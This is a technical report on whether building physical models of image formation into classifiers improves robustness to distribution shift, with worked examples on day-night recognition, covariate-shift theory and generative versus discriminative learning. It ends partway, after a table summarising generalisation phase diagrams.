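# Does explicit physical modelling make learned perception more robust to distribution shift?

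## The question, the kinds of classifier and how robustness is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a radar echo or a sound recording, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers are now built with machine learning, in which people label many examples and an algorithm adjusts the program's parameters until its answers match the labels. The trained classifier usually works well on new data of the same kind, but it tends to work less well under distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data it receives in use. One proposal for reducing this drop in performance is to build in known physics, such as how surfaces reflect light or how a lens projects a scene. The question here is whether that helps, and for which systems and shifts.

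An object recogniser trained on daytime photographs can become less accurate at night, even though only the light on the objects has changed. *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (Lengyel, Garg and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this with ten object classes. An ordinary network trained on daytime pictures correctly classified about 80% of the daytime test pictures and about 48% of the night ones. The 80% is its in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and the 48% is its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, measured on data drawn from a different distribution.

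Most people would build the recogniser by training a network to map pixels to labels, and hope that what it learns from daytime images carries over to the dark. Another approach is to model how a scene produces an image, predict how each candidate object would look under various lighting conditions, including darkness, and choose the combination of object and lighting whose predicted image best fits the real one.

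This second design needs a forward model, a function that predicts the sensor signal from the state of the world. When the form of that function comes from known physics or geometry and not only from data, it is a physical model. The Kubelka-Munk theory of reflection, from which Lengyel and colleagues start, supplies one. The light that reaches the camera from image location $x$ at wavelength $\lambda$ is

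$$E(\lambda,x)=e(\lambda,x)\left[(1-\rho_f(x))^2R_\infty(\lambda,x)+\rho_f(x)\right]$$

where $e$ is the spectrum of the light source, $R_\infty$ is the reflectivity of the material, and $\rho_f$ is the fraction of light that bounces straight off a shiny surface without picking up the material's colour. For a matt surface $\rho_f$ is close to zero and the equation shrinks to $E=eR_\infty$. Cut the lamp to a tenth and the signal falls to a tenth, while the reflectivity of the bicycle stays where it was. A program that contains this equation can represent a dark bicycle without any stored picture of one.

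The equation also omits some effects, such as camera sensor noise in dim light and glare inside the lens. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can represent the true process, and every physical model of a street at night is misspecified to some degree. A large part of the dispute is about how much harm this misspecification does.

### Kinds of classifier

The daytime network is an example-based classifier, which means that its information about the classes comes only from labelled examples. The definition covers programs that store the examples as templates and look for the nearest one, as well as programs that compress the examples into the weights of a network.

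The network is also discriminative, which is a statement about what it computes and not about where its knowledge came from. A discriminative classifier gives $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of class $y$ given input $x$, and does not model the inputs themselves. A generative classifier models $p(x\mid y)$, how inputs of each class are distributed, and reaches the class through Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

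The denominator is the same for every class, so the classifier picks the class with the largest product $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. Suppose a picture has density 0.006 under "bus" and 0.002 under "van", and that one in five vehicles on this road is a bus and the rest are vans. The products are 0.0012 and 0.0016, so the classifier picks "van", although the picture fits "bus" three times as well. If the camera moves to a depot where half the vehicles are buses and half are vans, only $p(y)$ has to change, and without any retraining the classifier gives the same picture a probability of 0.75 of being a bus.

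To turn a forward model into a classifier of this type, one has to deal with nuisance variables, the things that change the signal but not the class, such as brightness, viewpoint or noise level. Write them together as $n$. Then

$$p(x\mid y)=\int p(x\mid y,n)\,p(n\mid y)\,dn$$

If the forward model predicts the image $g(y,n)$ and the sensor adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each pixel, $\log p(x\mid y,n)$ equals $-\lVert x-g(y,n)\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so a good explanation has a small squared mismatch. Many systems skip the integral and search for the single best $n$. Render-and-compare methods do this by rendering a candidate object and pose, comparing the result with the input, and adjusting the candidate until the two match.

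To cope with night, such a system needs both a $g$ that produces correct dark images and a $p(n\mid y)$ that gives darkness some probability. Estimating $p(n\mid y)$ from daytime photographs alone would reintroduce the daytime bias, despite the physical model.

But Bayes' rule doesn't require physics, and generative classifiers vary in how much of it they use. In some, the forward model follows from physical law, as with the reflection equation. Others keep the geometry and learn the rest. For a car, for example, a three-dimensional shape and the rules of projection determine where each part appears in the image, and the model learns what each part looks like from photographs. Others learn the whole density from data. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion models (networks that learn to remove noise from images) on labelled pictures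 and used them to estimate $p(x\mid y)$. Their classifier is both generative and example-based. None of its variables represents the position of the lamp or camera, unless training happened to produce one that does.

So a generative classifier need not be physical. Li, Kumar and Pathak expect their classifiers to be more robust to shift, but for a reason unrelated to physics. Their reason is that a discriminative network can meet its training objective using a few convenient features, while a model of the entire input must also account for the others. If that is right, a physical generative classifier that beats a discriminative network may do so because it is generative, and an experiment that compares only those two cannot separate this effect from that of physical modelling.

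### Where physics can enter

Physics can enter in the decision rule, in the input representation or in the training data.

With physics in the decision rule, the system compares every input with physical predictions at run time, as in render-and-compare. With physics in the input representation, an ordinary discriminative network takes as input a quantity that, on physical grounds, the nuisance variable does not change, instead of raw pixels. For example, when the light dims evenly, the signal $E$ and its gradient across the image $E_x$ shrink by the same factor, so the ratio $E_x/E$ stays the same. Lengyel and colleagues feed edge maps built from such ratios into an otherwise standard network. With physics in the training data, a simulator renders scenes before training, such as night scenes, and the network learns from them, but the finished classifier contains no physical equation.

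People often conflate these claims, but a result for one is weak evidence for the others because the approaches fail in different ways. An error in the decision rule affects every comparison the system makes. An invariant can discard information the task needs. For example, a representation that ignores overall brightness cannot distinguish two classes that differ only in brightness. A faulty simulator adds artefacts to the training set that the network can learn.

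*Physics-Informed Computer Vision* (Banerjee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a review of more than 250 papers, offers the published classification closest to the one used here. It sorts methods by whether physics changes the data, the network architecture or the training loss. All three are ways to shape a learned model, so a system that decides by testing physical predictions against the input does not clearly fit any of them. The review also lists better predictions in scenarios unseen during training among the general benefits of physics-informed learning. This report examines that claim, which can be tested only after specifying where the physics is used and what kind of shift is meant.

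### Kinds of shift

*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) describes image formation as a causal chain. The chain starts with a concept of interest, such as a street sign. The environment adds weather, lighting and other objects, a sensor with its own lens and noise records the scene, and a rendering step such as JPEG compression may alter the recorded image. A shift can occur at any link, and a physical model can only help with the links it covers.

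The simplest kind of distribution shift is a change in nuisance variables, such as snow. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add snow and other changes gradually, from light snowfall to fully covered objects. It tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 such shifts at five severities, and their ranking changed with both the shift and its severity. A test with only two settings, snow and no snow, can therefore favour the wrong model. However, the snow is generated, so there is no particular reason to expect a model of real optics to handle it better.

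Other shifts change the make-up of the data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treat the training data as a mixture of domains, where a domain might be one hospital or one region of the world:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

If every test domain also occurs in training and only the weights $q_d$ differ, the shift is in group proportions. CelebA, a set of face photographs, contains very few blond men, so a hair-colour classifier can get most of its training pictures right by relying on gender. Gender is then a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the class in the training data but not after a shift. *Change is Hard* (2023) calls this case a spurious correlation and distinguishes it from attribute imbalance (where some kinds of example are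 merely rare), class imbalance, and attributes missing from the training data. The laws of optics do not link gender to hair colour, so a better lighting simulation will not correct this error.

If the test domains had zero weight in training, the system is working at a new site or with a new sensor. In one WILDS dataset, the task is to find tumour tissue on microscope slides from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes most of the variation between hospitals in such data to staining. Staining is a physical process with a fairly simple effect on colour, but a model of it would not account for the differences between patients.

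Synthetic corruption is the last kind. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage, each at five strengths, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large standard set of labelled photographs. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, is easy to run and exactly repeatable. Its fog is made with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates cloud-like random textures, rather than by calculating how droplets scatter light. A classifier with a correct model of real fog could have the wrong model for this fog, so a poor score there would be weak evidence about its performance on a foggy road.

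Drenkow and colleagues would count only some of these as distribution shifts. They treat snow in Florida as a rare sample from an unchanged distribution, and street signs from another country as a true change in the distribution. The distinction matters for theory, but the two cases are much the same for a system whose training set happened to contain no snow, and the broader sense of the term covers both.

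### Adversarial robustness and OOD detection

"Robustness" has other meanings as well. Adversarial robustness is resistance to small perturbations that someone has deliberately chosen to fool a classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich state the difference in two formulas. For a classifier $f$ and a set of corruptions $C$, corruption robustness is an average,

$$\mathbb E_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb P_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

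and adversarial robustness is a minimum,

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p<b}\ \mathbb P_{(x,y)}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where the budget $b$ keeps the perturbation $\delta$ small. Fog is the same for every classifier, whereas an attacker tailors $\delta$ to one. The two properties sometimes go together: Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against attacks also steadied a network's predictions under ordinary perturbations. But nothing guarantees it, and a record of surviving attacks is not by itself evidence about night driving.

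OOD detection means noticing that an input is unusual. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) uses a driving example to distinguish it from robustness to shift. A system that learned in sunny weather should still label a car in snow as a car, but it should reject a deer if it has no class for deer. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes new classes like the deer, rather than changes in appearance like the snow, as the mainstream concern of detection research. But some detection methods also reject inputs whose appearance has changed, so refusing to label the snowy car may count as a success in detection and a failure in robustness.

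A classifier can be good at telling its classes apart but bad at detecting inputs that belong to none of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may label an aeroplane with confidence if the aeroplane happens to share features that distinguish cats from dogs. Generative classifiers can also fail at detection, although they seem better suited to it because summing $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$ over the classes gives $p(x)$, which ought to be low for unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which generative models gave unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

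### Measures

The simplest measure of robustness is the accuracy drop, which is in-distribution accuracy minus OOD accuracy. A bad classifier can do well on this measure. For example, a program that guesses at random among ten classes is about 10% accurate both by day and by night, so its drop is about zero.

Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup of test data where the classifier does worst. In Koh and colleagues' example from satellite images of buildings and land, accuracy is 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, the worst region. The measure is useful because average accuracy can hide low accuracy on small groups. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with altered backgrounds, Li, Kumar and Pathak report 88.8% in-distribution accuracy for a standard discriminative network and 32.2% on its worst group. However, somebody has to name the groups beforehand, and images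 are rarely labelled with physical nuisance variables such as the angle of the sun.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a survey of 204 trained classifiers, proposed effective robustness to deal with a confounder: models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. They fit a curve $\beta$ to a reference set of standard models and define

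$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

The curve is a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on the logit scale, $\text{logit}(a)=\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the ranges near 0% and 100%. A model on the curve has $\rho=0$.

As an invented example, suppose the reference models follow $\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})=\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})-\log 3$, which means the shift divides the odds of a right answer by three. A model with 90% in-distribution accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which should fall to 3 to 1 after the shift, or 75% accuracy. A model with 75% in-distribution accuracy starts at 3 to 1 and should fall to even odds, or 50%.

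| | In-distribution | OOD | Drop | Value on the curve | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 75% | 0 |
| Model B | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 50% | +10 points |

Model A has the higher OOD accuracy but no effective robustness, because its OOD accuracy is exactly what one would expect from its in-distribution accuracy. Model B does ten points better than expected. The accuracy drop is 15 points for both, so it doesn't show this difference. Model A is still the better one to deploy, because it is more accurate after the shift. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) warns that a model can have high effective robustness and low OOD accuracy. For this reason, Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a modification causes. If B were model A with a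 physics-based input layer added, the layer would have done harm, with a relative robustness of 60 minus 75, or −15 points.

Effective robustness is reliable only if the curve it is measured from fits well. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives examples of shifts with no linear trend, so the fit needs checking each time. The meaning of "in-distribution" also becomes unclear when models learned from different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of photographs from the website Flickr, and a test set that is in-distribution for one group is not in-distribution for the other. This problem is worse with physical models. For a network trained on rendered scenes, renderings are in-distribution, and accuracy on real daytime photographs is already an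 OOD figure. A classifier whose predictions all come from equations has effectively no training distribution. One can still place either of them on a plot of night accuracy against day accuracy, but its height above the curve then mixes the effect of the physics with the effect of having learned from something else.

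## What theory predicts

A forward model lets a classifier separate the parts of a distribution shift that change from the parts that stay fixed. Take the earlier integral for $p(x\mid y)$ over the nuisance variables, now written $z$ so that $n$ can stand for the number of training examples, and suppose that $z$ is independent of the class, so that night falls on bicycles and bushes alike. When a camera moves from day to night work, the only thing that changes is $p(z)$, the frequency of each condition, because a bicycle in a given light still produces the same image. If the classes stay as common as before, the right classifier for the test distribution $T$ is

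$$p_T(y\mid x)\propto p(y)\int p(x\mid y,z)\,p_T(z)\,dz$$

As an invented example, suppose that a certain dim, blurry picture has these probabilities:

| | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Bush | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In a training set with 5% night pictures, the picture has probability 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00495 under "bicycle" and 0.0105 under "bush". If the two classes are equally common, the probability that it shows a bicycle is 0.32. At a site where 90% of the pictures are taken at night, the two figures become 0.0721 and 0.019, and the probability of a bicycle rises to 0.79. A discriminative network that had learned $p(y\mid x)$ perfectly from the training set would still output 0.32. Its weights don't store the share of night pictures as a separate number, so nobody can correct that share alone.

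Someone who knows the camera's schedule can simply type in the new $p(z)$. Otherwise one can estimate it from unlabelled test pictures $x_1,\dots,x_N$ by choosing the $p_T(z)$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_y p(y)\int p(x_i\mid y,z)\,p_T(z)\,dz$$

This needs no labels because it sums over the classes. Render-and-compare systems usually go further and fit $z$ afresh for each picture. That handles lighting that varies between pictures, but it discards any knowledge of which conditions are common.

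The new $p(z)$ leaves $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged if the picture determines the lighting. In that case $z$ is a function of $x$, and the integral reduces to $p(x\mid y,z(x))\,p(z(x))$. The factor $p(z(x))$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. A discriminative network then has the right target for both day and night, and its only problem is that its training set contains few or no dark pictures.

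The argument holds only if $p(x\mid y,z)$ is correct in the new conditions, including those absent from training, and $z$ is independent of the class. Independence fails for shortcut features such as gender in the CelebA photographs. One can replace $p(z\mid y)$ as well, but only after identifying gender as the variable to replace.

### A two-pixel example

A simple example is a camera with two pixels that views two classes of object. At brightness 1, class A produces the signal (4, 2) and class B produces (2, 2.5). An example-based classifier stores these two signals as templates and assigns a new signal to the class of the nearer template. A physical model predicts the signal as $x=bR$, where $R$ is the reflection pattern of the class and $b$ is an unknown brightness.

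An object of class A at brightness 0.3 gives (1.2, 0.6). The squared distance from this signal is 9.80 to template A and 4.25 to template B, so the template classifier picks B. Dimming has moved the signal towards zero, and B is the weaker of the two patterns. The brightness model fits A exactly with $b=0.3$. For B the best brightness is

$$\hat b=\frac{x\cdot R}{R\cdot R}=\frac{3.9}{10.25}\approx 0.38$$

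which leaves a squared mismatch of 0.32, so the model correctly picks A. (Fitting a known pattern with a free amplitude is also the idea behind the matched filter used in gravitational-wave detection.)

If haze is added, it scatters stray light into the camera and raises both pixels by 3. Haze also weakens the light from the object, but $b$ can account for that. The signal becomes (4.2, 3.6).

| Signal from an object of class A | Classifier | Mismatch with A | Mismatch with B | Choice |
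|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim: (1.2, 0.6) | Templates | 9.80 | 4.25 | B |
| Dim: (1.2, 0.6) | Free brightness | 0 | 0.32 | A |
| Dim with haze: (4.2, 3.6) | Templates | 2.60 | 6.05 | A |
| Dim with haze: (4.2, 3.6) | Free brightness | 1.80 | 1.06 | B |
| Dim with haze: (4.2, 3.6) | Free brightness and haze | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Dim with haze: (4.2, 3.6) | The same, brightness not negative | 0 | 0.18 | A |

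Template matching classifies the hazy signal correctly by luck, because the haze pushes the dim signal towards the bright template of A. With a haze of 1, the signal is (2.2, 1.6) and template B is nearer again. Template A is nearer only when the haze exceeds 1.85.

The brightness model still picks A at a haze of 1 but switches to B at about 1.9. It is misspecified in both cases, since no value of $b$ adds a constant to both pixels. But a misspecified model classifies correctly as long as the true class has the smallest mismatch. This one fails because the omitted effect resembles a difference between the classes. Haze makes the two pixels more nearly equal, and B's pixels are more nearly equal than A's. An omitted effect of the same size that changed the signal in another direction could have left the classification correct.

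With haze added to the model, as $x=bR+h\,(1,1)$, class A fits the hazy signal exactly with $b=0.3$ and $h=3$. But class B also fits it exactly, with $b=-1.2$ and $h=6.6$. Two free nuisance variables can reproduce any two pixel values, so the mismatch can no longer distinguish the classes. Only the physical rule that the brightness $b$ cannot be negative favors A. Under that rule, the best fit for B is $b=0$ and $h=3.9$, with a mismatch of 0.18.

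The extra freedom lowers accuracy even in clear air. With the haze term and the rule about brightness, the classifier can use only which of the two pixels is brighter, and for B the two are close in brightness. Suppose objects of both classes appear at brightness 0.3 without haze, and the sensor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel. The brightness model then misclassifies about 2% of the Bs, and the model with the haze term about 14%. Both classify more than 99% of the As correctly.

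Ruling out negative brightness would not always be enough either. A class C with pattern (3, 2) would fit the hazy signal exactly with $b=0.6$ and $h=2.4$, both physically possible. To choose between A and C, the classifier would have to know which combinations of light and haze are more common, which is $p(z)$ again. Real images have far more than two pixels, so adding one haze term usually makes classes only slightly harder to tell apart. It becomes a problem again when a model has many free nuisance variables, or when changing one of them alters the signal in much the same way as changing the class.

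### Correct and incorrect models under covariate shift

Most of the statistical theory of misspecification under shift concerns covariate shift, where $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Night pictures satisfy this condition if the lighting is visible in them, but the bicycle-and-bush example does not.

The standard way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make the training labels most probable. One might worry that daytime pictures dominate this choice simply because there are so many of them. A possible correction is to weight each training example by

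$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

where $S$ is the source, or training, distribution. A kind of picture that is ten times as common in the test data then counts ten times as much. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that with many examples this ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model. For a well-specified model, in which some parameter value $\theta^*$ gives the true $p(y\mid x)$, he found that the best weighting is none at all.

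Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for why a well-specified model needs no correction. For every single input $x$,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\ge 0$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is never negative. So $\theta^*$ does at least as well as any other parameter value at every input, and therefore also on average over day pictures, night pictures or any mixture. A misspecified model has no parameter value that is best at every input. Reducing its error at some inputs increases it at others, and the best compromise depends on the mixture of inputs.

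In an invented example, the true relation is $y=x^2$ and the model is a line $y=\beta x$, fitted by least squares, which is maximum likelihood for Gaussian noise. In training, 90% of the inputs are $x=1$ and 10% are $x=3$. In the test data the proportions are reversed. The unweighted fit gives $\beta=2$, so it predicts 6 at $x=3$, where the true value is 9, and its mean squared error on the test data is 8.2. Weighting the training points by 1/9 at $x=1$ and 9 at $x=3$ gives $\beta\approx 2.98$ and reduces the error to 0.40. Fitting $y=\beta x^2$ instead gives $\beta=1$ on either mixture, so reweighting is unnecessary.

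Shimodaira's result left open what happens with limited data, and whether some cleverer method could beat maximum likelihood. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answered both questions for a broad class of parametric models. With enough examples, the excess loss of plain maximum likelihood on the test distribution is at most of order

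$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

up to a logarithmic factor, and no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Here $\mathcal I_S$ is the Fisher information of the training distribution, which measures how precisely the training data determine each parameter, and $\mathcal I_T$ measures how much each parameter matters for the test loss.

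The shift still increases the number of training examples needed. For linear regression with $d$ inputs, trained on inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 and tested on inputs with mean vector $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the trace is $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2+\sigma^2d$. With ten inputs and $\sigma=1$, moving the mean by a distance of 10 raises the trace from 10 to 110, so reaching the same test accuracy takes about eleven times as many training examples under any weighting scheme.

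Ge and colleagues prove that when a model is misspecified, plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters however much data there is, in cases where weighted maximum likelihood converges to the right ones. But their guarantee for weighting requires $w(x)$ to be bounded. A training set with no night pictures breaks this condition because there are none to weight up, so the classifier has to extrapolate.

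Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. If so, the theorem would cover networks too, and it would not by itself be a reason to prefer physical models, even if they are closer to the truth.

That seems to overrate the networks. The theorem also requires the training data to determine the parameters ($\mathcal I_S$ must be invertible), and it applies only above a certain sample size. For linear regression, this threshold grows from order $d$ under a small shift to order $d^3$ under a large one. A large network trained only in daylight can have many weight settings that agree on every daytime picture but disagree at night. In the model $x=bR$, daytime pictures do determine $R$, and the same $R$ applies in the dark. This is a better theoretical reason to expect physics to help than well-specification alone, but it holds only where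 $x=bR$ is accurate enough, as the haze example showed.

In practice, error in the model and shift in the data usually occur together. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, separate them by comparing three distributions. Wrong assumptions and small samples create a gap between the training distribution and the one the classifier has learned, and shift creates a gap between the training distribution and the test distribution. Without labelled test data nobody can measure the combined gap. Detavernier and De Bock therefore compute how large a gap a given prediction would survive. For a generative classifier with discrete features, they mix a fraction $\epsilon$ of an arbitrary other distribution into the learned one and find the point at which the predicted class can change:

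$$\epsilon=\frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta},\qquad \Delta=P(\hat c,x)-\max_{c\neq\hat c}P(c,x)$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted class. For the dim picture at the night site, the joint probabilities are 0.036 for "bicycle" and 0.0095 for "bush", so $\epsilon$ is about 0.026. An error in 2.6% of the model's probability, if it fell in the worst place, would be enough to reverse the answer. Detavernier and De Bock found that measures of this kind can sort reliable predictions from unreliable ones better than standard uncertainty estimates, including under shift. They help to decide which predictions to pass to a person, and leave the accuracy of the classifier itself as it was.

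### Generative and discriminative learning without physics

Physical classifiers that use render-and-compare are also generative, so theory about generative classifiers without physics is relevant to them. The traditional advice is against using generative classifiers. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik held that one should solve the classification problem directly, without first solving a more general one, and modelling $p(x\mid y)$ is a more general problem than finding $p(y\mid x)$.

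Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, tested this advice by comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression. Naive Bayes is generative and estimates the distribution of each feature within each class, treating the features as independent given the class. Logistic regression is discriminative and fits $p(y\mid x)$ directly, with log-odds that are a weighted sum of the features. In the versions they compare, both methods separate the classes with a flat boundary and differ only in how they choose it.

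With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes. The proof is simple, at least for the version that Ng and Jordan analyse, which directly minimises the number of training errors. That version converges to the best flat boundary, and naive Bayes also converges to a flat boundary, so it cannot do better.

With little data the order can reverse. Logistic regression needs on the order of $d$ examples, where $d$ is the number of features, to get close to its final error, whereas naive Bayes may need only on the order of $\log d$, because it estimates each feature's probabilities separately. With $N$ examples of a class, the chance that one estimated probability is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\epsilon^2N}$. Yes-or-no features have $2d$ such probabilities, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most $4d\,e^{-2\epsilon^2N}$. Doubling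 the number of features doubles this bound, and if $\epsilon=0.1$, about 35 more examples of each class bring it back down for any $d$.

Accurate estimates give accurate decisions only if the total evidence is usually well away from a tie. Ng and Jordan show that this condition holds when a fixed share of the features is informative and the features are not too strongly dependent. Their experiments on 15 small datasets mostly matched the prediction: naive Bayes did better with little training data, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the data grew. In a few cases logistic regression did not catch up, mainly where the dataset was too small to show whether it eventually would.

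*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) redoes the analysis for more than two classes and for the logistic loss, which people use in practice because minimising the number of errors directly is computationally impractical. The $\log d$ and $d$ rates still hold, under the added assumption that a linear classifier can come close to the best possible logistic loss. Zheng, Wu and colleagues then trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on features from seven pretrained vision networks, varying the number of labelled images from two standard datasets. Naive Bayes approached its own final error faster every time. But fast learning helps little if the method converges to a poor classifier, and naive Bayes was more accurate than logistic regression on small training sets in only about half of the experiments, mostly those with networks that had learned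 from labels or captions.

All of these results assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so they do not address distribution shift. The "best" flat boundary is best for the training distribution, and it may well rely on a shortcut feature. The learning rates still matter to someone refitting a classifier at a new site with twenty labelled examples from that site. A generative model then has a fair chance of being the better choice, if its assumptions are not too far off.

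### Core features, shortcuts and noise

Li, Kumar and Pathak, whose diffusion classifiers did well on several shift benchmarks, also analysed an artificial problem in which the shift is part of the set-up. The label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$, and the input has three kinds of feature:

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2),\qquad x_{\text{short}}=\begin{cases}yB&\text{with probability }\rho\\-yB&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)$$

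The classifier should use the core feature. The shortcut has scale $B$ and reliability $\rho=0.9$, so its sign is right in 90% of cases (the majority group) and wrong in the other 10% (the minority group). The remaining features, about a thousand, are pure noise. A classifier that relies on the shortcut loses accuracy if minority cases become more common after training.

The generative method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which models each class $y$ as a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_y$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and weights the features by $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1})$. The discriminative method is unregularised logistic regression.

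With unlimited data one can work out the LDA weights by hand. The noise features have the same mean in both classes and get no weight. For the core feature the means differ by 2 and the variance is $\sigma^2$. For a shortcut with $B=1$ the means differ by $2(2\rho-1)=1.6$ and the variance is $4\rho(1-\rho)=0.36$. The weight of the shortcut relative to the core feature is therefore

$$r=\frac{1.6/0.36}{2/\sigma^2}\approx 2.22\,\sigma^2$$

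At $\sigma=0.15$ this is 0.05, so the shortcut has 5% of the core feature's weight and LDA classifies almost all cases correctly in both groups. At $\sigma=0.6$ it is 0.80. The shortcut favours the wrong class in minority cases, so accuracy there falls to $\Phi\big((1-r)/\sigma\big)=\Phi(0.33)$, or about 63%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

LDA is also misspecified here, because it treats the shortcut as Gaussian when it takes only two values. The true log-odds are $2x_{\text{core}}/\sigma^2+x_{\text{short}}\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, so at $\sigma=0.6$ the shortcut's weight relative to the core feature should be 0.40, half of what LDA gives it.

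| Classifier at $\sigma=0.6$, unlimited data | Relative shortcut weight | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| True $p(y\mid x)$ | 0.40 | 99.0% | 84.3% | 97.5% |
| LDA | 0.80 | 99.9% | 63.1% | 96.2% |

Compared with using the core feature alone, LDA gains one point of overall accuracy and loses 32 points on the minority. About 21 of those 32 points come from the misspecification. Even a perfect model of the training distribution would lose the other 11, because the shortcut is informative there, so more data of the same kind would not recover them. Someone who knew which feature was the shortcut could set $\rho$ to 1/2 in the generative model, which removes the shortcut's weight and restores 95.2% on the minority. This again replaces $p(z\mid y)$ and depends on the same outside knowledge.

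Logistic regression is well specified for this problem, so with unlimited data it reaches the middle row of the table and beats LDA. Any advantage of LDA must therefore come from limited data, and Li, Kumar and Pathak found a large advantage at $\sigma=0.15$. With 1,026 features and a noise variance of 0.36, the two methods had similar in-distribution accuracy, but LDA was almost equally accurate on the majority and minority groups. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression relied on it heavily until it had thousands.

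When a flat boundary can separate the training data perfectly, logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The noise part of a typical example has a length of about 19, compared with about 1 for the core feature, so the classifier can push individual training examples to the correct side by memorising their noise. It can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the minority cases that the shortcut gets wrong, but the memorised noise does not help it classify new data.

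This advantage differs from the one Ng and Jordan found for naive Bayes. They point out that a Gaussian model with a full covariance matrix, such as LDA, cannot learn much faster than logistic regression, because the estimated matrix has no inverse until the number of examples is of order $d$. In the artificial problem, the benefit is in how the model distributes weight among the features, which has little effect on in-distribution accuracy.

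LDA's protection against shortcuts also depends on a reliable core feature. When Li, Kumar and Pathak raised $\sigma$ from 0.15 to 0.6, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. This is consistent with LDA's weights for unlimited data, which favour the features that vary least within a class relative to the difference between the classes. Those weights protect against shortcuts only if the core feature is one of those features.

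To find where each method performs best, they fixed the training set at 32 examples with 1,024 features and varied the shortcut scale $B$ and the noise variance, for several values of $\sigma$. They call the results generalisation phase diagrams, after the charts that show whether a substance is solid or liquid at a given temperature and pressure.

| Region | In-distribution winner | OOD winner |
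|---|---|---|
| Low noise | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| Moderate noise and a strong enough shortcut | Logistic regression | LDA |
| High noise | LDA | LDA |

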